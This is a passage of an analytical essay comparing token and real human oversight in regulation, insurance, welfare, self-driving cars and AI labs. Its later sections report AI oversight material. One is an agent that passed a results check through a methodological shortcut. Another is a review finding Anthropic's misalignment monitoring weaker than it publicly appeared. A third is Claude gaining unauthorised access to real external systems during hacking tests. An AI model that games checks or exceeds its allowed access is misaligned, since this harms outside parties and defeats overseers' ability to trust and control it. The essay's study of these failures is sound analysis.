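A weak scheme can do harm even if its members behave as before, because regulators may watch them less. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, looked for this effect in OSHA's inspections. Some inspections follow an accident or a complaint, while others are planned and not triggered by a plant's current performance. If membership makes inspectors more lenient, the effect should be clearest in planned inspections.

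Li and Khanna found strong evidence that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and those they had may have been more lenient. Members were no less likely to have some kind of inspection, but planned inspections are more stringent than other kinds, so Li and Khanna conclude that members received significantly less attention from the regulator. In an earlier version of the paper, *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2016), they explain that they also allowed for the possibility that inspections had influenced companies' decisions to join.

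This is the most direct evidence so far that formal oversight can displace substantive oversight. A company's promise to supervise itself partly replaced visits by officials who could impose penalties. Unlike risk compensation or organisational licensing, this effect does not require the company's managers or staff to have become less careful. Meyer and Rowan anticipated something similar in their work on decoupling, where they expected outside inspectors to accept credentials at face value.

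Li and Khanna measured planned inspections relative to other types, so the balance could shift for reasons other than leniency. Suppose each group has 100 plants and receives ten inspections a year in total, of which six are planned for non-members and four for members. The rest follow accidents, complaints or other triggers. Inspectors may have planned fewer visits to members because they trusted them too much, or because answering more complaints about members left less time for planned visits.

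The relief could also be sensible if members had far fewer accidents than they would have had outside the scheme, since OSHA could then reasonably spend more of its time elsewhere. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program openly exempts workplaces from routine inspections if they maintain comprehensive safety management and low injury rates. Responsible Care did not require low injury rates. If its safety benefit faded after the early years, as Li and colleagues found, a regulator who kept trusting membership would have been relying on out-of-date evidence.

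Voluntary schemes may also weaken public support for new laws. In a survey experiment described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), people rated their support for strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, before and after reading that companies would regulate themselves. They read that either half or all of the companies would use containers with either 30 or 70 per cent recycled material. The number of companies taking part affected support more than how much they promised. A modest promise by a whole industry could therefore do more to prevent a law than a serious promise by half of it. By analogy, if every hospital had a doctor sign its AI results, the public might see little need for regulation, however quickly the doctors signed.

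### When companies keep their promises

Many organisations that make a symbolic promise to regulate themselves keep it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations are more likely to keep such a promise when regulators watch them and their competitors closely, and when they make it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Organisations with a poor record of obeying the law are significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's wish to do the right thing but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

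Responsible Care did badly by these standards. It attracted the companies that polluted most for their size and industry, which may well have been the least likely to keep their promises. Its members also received fewer planned inspections, although close monitoring helps ensure that companies keep such promises. A regulator that inspects companies less in return for a promise may therefore be removing their main reason to keep it.

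An organisation's record can help a regulator decide whether to trust it. Toffel and Short (2008) asked in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* whether facilities that voluntarily report their own violations also police themselves effectively. They found strong evidence of this among facilities with clean records and none among those with worse ones. For AI, this suggests judging an organisation's claim of human oversight partly by its past conduct. A hospital that has withdrawn a faulty tool before deserves more trust than one that has repeatedly hidden mistakes, even if both have a doctor sign every result.

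The finding about threats is compatible with the case for strict enforcement, because watching an organisation closely is different from forcing it to make a promise. A company that joins a scheme to escape a penalty achieves its aim by joining. One that joins freely, and knows that inspectors will keep coming, has reasons to do what the scheme requires. The new risk committees that Dodd-Frank imposed on banks may have made little difference partly because the banks had not wanted them.

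Independent certification has worked better elsewhere. Companies that adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, can have outsiders certify that they meet it. Li and colleagues cite two studies, by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and by Toffel (2006), in which certified facilities improved their environmental performance. Toffel found that the standard worked better for early adopters. Later adopters may have wanted the certificate mainly because their competitors had one. If so, a standard could become more symbolic as it spreads.

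King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to supervise one another's safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Nuclear companies were few and competed less than chemical companies, so they had less to gain by cutting corners at one another's expense. The institute could also call on the government. It twice passed its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

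## Accident and inquiry reports on AI with a human check on paper

The studies of banks and chemical companies compared many organisations, but could rarely show why managers had dropped a particular safeguard. Accident investigators and courts can question the managers and read their documents. However, they look only at organisations where something has gone wrong, and not, for example, at a test car whose operator braked in time. Their findings therefore cannot show how often human checks fail, or whether organisations with a token check fail more often than those with none.

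Of the four systems described below, only Uber's self-driving car interpreted its surroundings. The other three mostly matched records or applied fixed rules, but the same questions arise about the people who were supposed to check them.

### One operator in a self-driving test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

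Uber required its operators to watch the road, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Operators also noted unusual events on a tablet. Vasquez could override the automated system, which switched off as soon as she steered or braked. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact.

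In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Vasquez had causal power and could have seen the danger, but lacked self-control. The NTSB treats such lapses as a predictable result of automation that rarely fails.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. Vasquez could evidently respond to a warning, since she had taken control three seconds after an alert earlier in the trip, but this one came far too late.

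#### What Uber left to the operator

Uber designed the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system also would not brake hard if that could only soften a collision, not prevent it. The operator was the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Here the NTSB directly links a missing safeguard to reliance on a human.

The link is weaker for the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its braking prevented the car from hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. By December 2018, Uber had changed its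 radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system took priority, so the problem could be solved within about nine months. Uber may not have fixed it earlier because it trusted its operators, but the NTSB does not report that anyone at the company gave this as a reason.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one operator. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Uber thus weakened a check and expanded a hazardous activity in the same decision. That would be risk compensation if its managers believed that one operator was nearly as good as two. But they may have just wanted to run more cars with the same staff, and the NTSB does not say how many errors they expected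 an operator to catch.

They had some reason to doubt it. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator. Supervisors seldom looked at the videos, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

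The operator's presence also exempted Uber from a state safety declaration. On 1 March 2018, Arizona's governor ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars met certain safety conditions. Uber kept a person in its cars, so it filed nothing. As with New York's hiring law, giving a human a role removed a legal duty, however well the human did the job. The declaration would probably not have saved Herzberg, since companies had 60 days to file it and the state had no process for verifying it.

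#### Who paid for the crash

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Polk (2019), a county attorney who took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her letter. Prosecutors did charge the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had put her in the car alone.

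Vasquez fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, but Uber also faced consequences. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019). When it resumed testing elsewhere, it put a second person back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

### Doctors who signed denials in batches

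In many US states, a health insurer may not reject a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") lists tests and treatments and the conditions for which Cigna accepts them. If a claim does not match the list, the computer marks it for denial and a doctor signs it off in a batch. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. One said it took ten seconds to clear 50 claims. Each month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these claims.

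#### How a cheap signature increased denials

ProPublica's account shows how a nominal check can increase the activity it is supposed to control. Denying a claim the conventional way, with a nurse screening it and a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so for inexpensive tests it was cheaper for Cigna to pay the bill without review. Signing denials in batches removed most of that cost.

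In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test. Cigna added it after estimating that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A conventional review of each refusal would probably have cost more than that.

Insiders at Cigna knew that the check was nominal, but valued the signature because state rules required a doctor. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. Another former official recalled that executives thought the system might fall into a legal grey zone, but that the company's lawyers approved it. If Cigna had openly used no doctor, the state rules would have been an obstacle to the denials, and it might have gone on paying the claims.

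Some of the denials were presumably correct, since Muney said the list was meant to stop unnecessary or even harmful care. ProPublica does not give an error rate, and appeals are a poor way to estimate one because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden appealed after receiving a bill for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

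#### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is denied care because reviews take place after treatment. It did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. It also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, as Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Cigna later told a court that the ProPublica article was "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

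That court is hearing a proposed class action that patients filed in California in July 2023. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using the process to decide whether certain services are medically necessary.

The judge, Dale Drozd, issued the main ruling so far on 31 March 2025 (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). He dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that having a medical director push the button conflicted with the plain language of the health plan. He has ruled only on whether the patients had a case to argue, not yet on whether their account is true.

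By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained. They and Cigna asked for a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients (*Joint Stipulation and (Proposed) Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. In the meantime, patients have borne the cost of any wrongful denials they did not successfully appeal.

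### Fraud findings with and without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency allows a rare comparison between automated decisions with and without a human. From October 2013 to August 2015 it used a system called MiDAS to identify and penalise people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS decided some cases alone and passed others to an investigator.

The state later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from this period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

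| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93 per cent, including one by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. The later figure of 85 per cent covers far more cases. In most of the cases where the fraud finding was reversed, people had still been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud.

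The difference between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that even an unreliable human check is much better than none. But the state did not explain how it chose which cases to refer, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Investigators also had contact with the claimants in their cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Claimants' explanations of gaps in the records may do more to prevent errors than the officials' review.

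The figures do not show the investigators' catch rate either, because the review covered only people the agency had penalised and left out any cases that investigators had dropped. If both groups began with 85 wrong findings in every 100, and investigators dropped only wrong ones, they would have had to drop about 73 of the 85 (a catch rate of 86 per cent) to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44 per cent.

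Investigators probably did not do that well, because they let through many errors of one kind. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the reversals partway through the review. Of the 14,454 cases with some staff involvement that the agency had rechecked by then, it had reversed 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so somebody who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been working in March. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13 per cent.

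Averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who followed it would have confirmed the computer's mistake. Correct records helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County, but they are little use to a reviewer who has to apply the same faulty rule as the computer. More time per case would not have helped much unless investigators had also been allowed to reject the rule.

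MiDAS is also evidence against the idea that only a token check encourages an organisation to do more. It ran with no human backup for 22 months, according to Government Technology. Critics told Michigan Public (2015) that it produced far more fraud findings per case during that time than staff had. The agency expanded a harmful activity after it removed people from many decisions, because issuing accusations by computer costs the agency almost nothing.

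Claimants first lost benefits and paid penalties. The state then refunded more than $20.8 million to people after reversing the findings against them. The Ford School reports that people who sued also won a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years.

### Robodebt and the removal of human review

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it tried to recover supposed welfare overpayments through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A computer spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

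Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each, and so had concealed A$13,000 while on benefits.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt largely removed this step and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. This review could not have reassured anyone in government, because the government itself had removed it. The human check was not the only missing safeguard. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful.

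The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It later refunded or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Robodebt shows that an organisation can do enormous harm without a token reviewer to reassure it or take the blame, but not whether such a reviewer would have made things better or worse. Michigan's investigators confirmed many findings that rested on the same kind of averaging. This suggests that an Australian official told to sign each debt notice, and given no other source of information, would probably have confirmed most of them too.

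### How the failures came to light, and who took the blame

| Case | Human role | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | One operator per car | About 5 months | A death |
| Cigna | Doctors signing in batches | More than 10 years before the press reports | Internal records and former employees |
| MiDAS | None in most cases, an investigator in the rest | 22 months | Complaints, two professors and a member of Congress |
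| Robodebt | Largely removed | About 4 years | Complaints, press reports and court cases |

In Michigan, two professors sent their concerns to the US Department of Labor, and Congressman Sander Levin asked for the review that measured the errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automated findings in August 2015. A later agreement with people who had sued the agency made the change binding, as the agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

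Blame fell on more senior people in the two cases where a computer had decided alone. Michigan moved the head of its unemployment agency to other work, and Australia's royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials. In Tempe, the operator in the car was convicted, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. We would expect this difference if blame transfer occurs. Cigna does not fit the pattern, because the patients sued the company and not the doctors who had signed their letters. A public agency that wrongly accuses thousands of people may also attract political blame whether or not an official signed the letters.

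Cigna's practice lasted longest, and the doctors' signatures may have helped conceal it. A patient who reads that a doctor has found a test unnecessary has less reason to suspect a computer. But the practice may also have lasted because the bills were small and because a private insurer can keep its records closed more easily than a public agency that answers to legislators. Van Terheyden, who pursued his $350 through two appeals, was himself a physician, and the vague wording above the doctor's signature made him suspicious.

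## Formal oversight in AI companies and their customers: surveys, usage data and outside reviews

Reporters needed internal records and former employees to find out how fast Cigna's doctors signed denials. The makers of coding agents can count approvals far more easily. A coding agent writes and runs software for its user, and by default it asks permission before steps such as changing a file. Each request is a small human check, and a single task can produce many.

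### How often users approve an agent's requests

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 93 per cent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). This high approval rate fits the complaint by Mitchell and colleagues that people stop reading such requests, but does not prove it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would do harm. A user who refuses 70 requests may have stopped all 20 harmful ones or none. If she refuses at random, she will stop one or two on average. Anthropic would have to report how many harmful requests users refused to tell these cases apart.

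In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step (a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms) and started watching for trouble, while keeping the ability to interrupt (a switch).

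This could be better oversight than clicking "approve" on everything. The figures don't establish that, because a user may interrupt an agent after changing her mind about a design rather than to prevent damage. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

Anthropic has reduced the number of permission requests. In October 2025 it introduced a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections and lets it act freely within those limits. In the company's own use, this cut requests by 84 per cent. In March 2026 it added "auto mode", in which a second AI model blocks actions that it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic tested this model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The model missed 17 per cent of them, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions.

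Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who had switched off permission requests, but not as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. Whether it makes a user safer therefore depends on what she did before. A user who had no check gains one that catches about 83 per cent of these errors. She could then give the agent nearly six times as much work before more errors got through than when she had no check, by the formula used for the three hospitals. A user who used to read every request carefully may lose protection from the first day. The test was small, though, and a user who trusts auto mode may give the agent more dangerous work as well as a larger amount.

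### What users of agents can know, observe and control

An approval means little if the user cannot tell what she is approving. Passi and Singh studied this problem in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, at a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that a user can intervene in time only if she knows what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control how it works. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on letting users intervene and neglected helping them understand and observe the agent, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work.

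One task shows how an agent can pass a check of its results without following the intended method. The scientists gave an agent data on how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on or off. It was supposed to average the speeds of each fly and then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

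The shortcut matters because it may give a wrong result next time. If three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, an agent that uses only the middle fly's speed gets the correct average of 10. If it uses either of the others, it is wrong by 6. A reviewer who sees only the correct answer has no reason to doubt the agent.

Reading the full log of an AI system's work is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages in a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read it, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

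The laboratory's lead researcher used quicker checks. In a task about how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines do not alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He also described a smaller fault that this plot might not reveal. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others 1. An agent that confuses them attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the program runs without errors and the graph can still look right.

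Users can also try to prevent errors by giving more detailed instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better when the instructions spelled out the method, but it cost more to run. The scientists also worried that by supplying the method they were doing the difficult part themselves. This limits what an organisation can expect to gain from telling staff to write more detailed instructions, because writing them uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

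These scientists' job was to find the agents' mistakes, so an office worker with a deadline would probably find fewer. Passi and Singh do not measure how many errors users catch or whether employers delegate more work when a user is nominally in charge, but they identify arrangements that an outsider could inspect. An organisation should decide who may stop an agent or withdraw its access, give that person time for the work, and secure access to the supplier's records before anything goes wrong. If it has named a responsible employee but done none of this, the oversight is probably nominal.

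### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers also use agents inside their own companies, where an undetected fault could affect the next generation of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The safeguards include automated monitoring of internal AI use, sandboxes and reviews of proposed code changes.

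METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a best guess, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

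If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the risk could rise as models improve, even if Anthropic's monitoring stays the same. Similarly, a hospital might see few patients harmed because its AI tool handled only simple scans. That record would be little evidence of how well the doctor who signs the results checks them, and managers would be wrong to cite it as a reason to give the tool harder cases.

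The finding about monitoring shows that outsiders could have overestimated the share of errors Anthropic's monitoring caught. It does not show that the company's managers did, since they had access to the missing examples. Evidence of risk compensation would have to include the managers' own estimate of that share when they decided how freely to use a new model.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has developed ways to translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company uses monitors based on them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team's Jack Lindsey wrote in December that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation to avoid looking closely at a weak safeguard, but here staff published the weakness. In the model with belief and blame,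 a hospital that knows its check is weak expands much less than one that overrates it. However, Lindsey's remark covers only one kind of monitor, and it protects people only if those who decide how to use the models act on it.

Anthropic has also overlooked a failed safeguard. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, and now rates the related chemical and biological risks as worse than before. The safeguard was technical, not human, but the company relied on it for eleven months while it was partly missing. The commentary also notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's first such assessment, published as a trial in 2025 with a review by METR, had also rated this risk very low.

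### Whether METR is a substantive check

METR's October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that, a month later, METR's researchers received access similar to that of employees.

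Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected the comparison with banks. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that its research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to decline the audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority, because that authority comes from the law.

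In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, Anthropic has given METR more epistemic access but little causal power. METR has some influence over what the company publishes, though persuading a company to rewrite a report is much easier than persuading it to withdraw a model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier assessment of the risk that AI would automate Anthropic's research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It then issued an updated review ahead of expected changes to the public report.

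Giving outside reviewers better access can also lead to findings that a company may not welcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

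The public has to trust METR's account of redacted material. After METR published a related report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic to explain what it had removed. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined in December to give the committee the information, saying that it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

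Even an honest reviewer could displace a stronger check. In the chemical industry, regulators planned fewer inspections of companies that belonged to Responsible Care, although the scheme had little power over its members. If legislators similarly took METR's access as a reason not to create a regulator with legal powers, the public could lose more than it gained. The committee's letter suggests that, in Britain at least, METR's work has so far led politicians to ask more questions.

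### Safety frameworks and the risks developers take

Many developers publish a safety framework listing the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, had a panel of experts grade eight developers for its *AI Safety Index* in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range.

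These grades cannot show whether frameworks make developers safer, because the panel gave credit for having a framework and for publishing information. A developer whose staff ignored an impressive framework would still score well unless someone revealed that they ignored it. The top three companies were also among those building the most capable models, so the developers with the best frameworks may have been doing the most dangerous work. Having a framework may reassure developers enough to take more risks, or companies at the frontier may face more pressure to write one. Responsible Care had the same selection effect, since companies that polluted more were more likely to join.

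A better comparison would use outside measurements of what each developer does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside their companies would escape control. The assessment was a pilot and did not rank the companies. Meta's participation shows that a company with a poor grade for its published policies can still accept outside scrutiny. But participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have stayed away.

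A framework also restrains a developer only if the developer keeps to it when doing so becomes a disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were under control. Calvin also objected that a separate compliance document contains no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended both choices as necessary for flexibility. He pointed to decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying a model and adding strong safeguards against biological weapons.

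If Calvin is right, the framework became weaker just as the models became more capable. But Calvin could make this complaint only because Anthropic had published both versions. Critics have no such text to cite against a developer that never promised to stop. A formal commitment may restrain a company in this way even if the company can change it.

No published data show whether adopting a framework makes a developer take more or less risk. Researchers would need to know, for example, how many agents a company ran without monitoring before and after it adopted a framework, and how long it tested each model before letting its own staff use it. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish frameworks, which might allow a study like those of the Dodd-Frank Act. But the law covers only a few companies, and it was already hard to draw conclusions from the four new risk officers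 in the bank study.

### Surveys of companies that use AI

Surveys of companies that use AI could in principle provide the numbers that studies of developers lack, because far more companies use AI than develop it. But most research does not describe human oversight precisely enough for this. The review behind *LAAF* covered 122 studies from 2022 to early 2026 and found that they often recommend human oversight without saying who reviews what, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule the system. Studies of governance did not measure how well oversight worked or whether injured people received redress.

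Figures from commercial surveys are easy to misread. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 97 per cent of organisations that had suffered a security incident involving AI lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems. We can infer little from this about whether controls work without knowing how common they were among organisations that had no incident. If 97 per cent of those organisations also lacked them, the controls would have made no visible difference. Access controls are also different from human review, and IBM sells security products.

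In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, about half of the respondents whose organisations used AI had seen it do some kind of harm, most often through inaccurate output. The companies that gained most from AI were more likely than others to have rules on when a human must validate its output, but also more likely to report certain harms, such as infringing intellectual property.

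Human validation did not necessarily cause these harms. The successful companies used AI for about twice as many purposes, and a company with 20 uses will have twice as many incidents as one with 10 if each use is equally risky. Validation rules may have encouraged managers to expand their use of AI, as risk compensation predicts, or managers may have expanded first and then needed rules. Companies that validate output also have more opportunities to notice errors.

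### Detection bias

This last problem, called detection bias, affects almost every comparison based on reported incidents. An organisation can report only what it finds:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share that the organisation finds

The three hospitals from the first section show how misleading this can be. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hospital with no check and the one with a nominal check each later discover 10 per cent of the errors that reach patients, while the one with a substantive check discovers 60 per cent because it has a team that follows up on patients.

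| Hospital | Errors reaching patients per month | Share discovered later | Errors reported per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, openly | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Nominal check | 11.4 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Substantive check | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |

The hospital that harms the fewest patients reports more than four times as many errors as either of the others. A regulator who relied on these reports would investigate the wrong hospital and see almost no difference between the other two.

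The bias may even make a nominal check look safer than no check. If ward doctors are slower to question a result that carries a colleague's signature, the hospital with the nominal check might discover only 8 per cent of its errors. It would then report 0.9 a month, fewer than the hospital with no check, and would appear the safest of the three while doing the most harm. Its board would also take the low figure as proof that the signature works.

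#### Four incidents at Anthropic

The number of known incidents depends on how a company searches for them, as a case at Anthropic shows. In several tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's AI, Claude, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company searched for such cases.

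Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

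The number of known incidents rose by a third because someone searched another place, without any new misconduct by the models. The incident rate is even less informative. Anthropic found one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one per 120 million in the last, mainly because the last search also included a huge number of other transcripts, many of them from training environments and from tests unrelated to hacking. A developer could therefore make its models look safer by counting more harmless activity.

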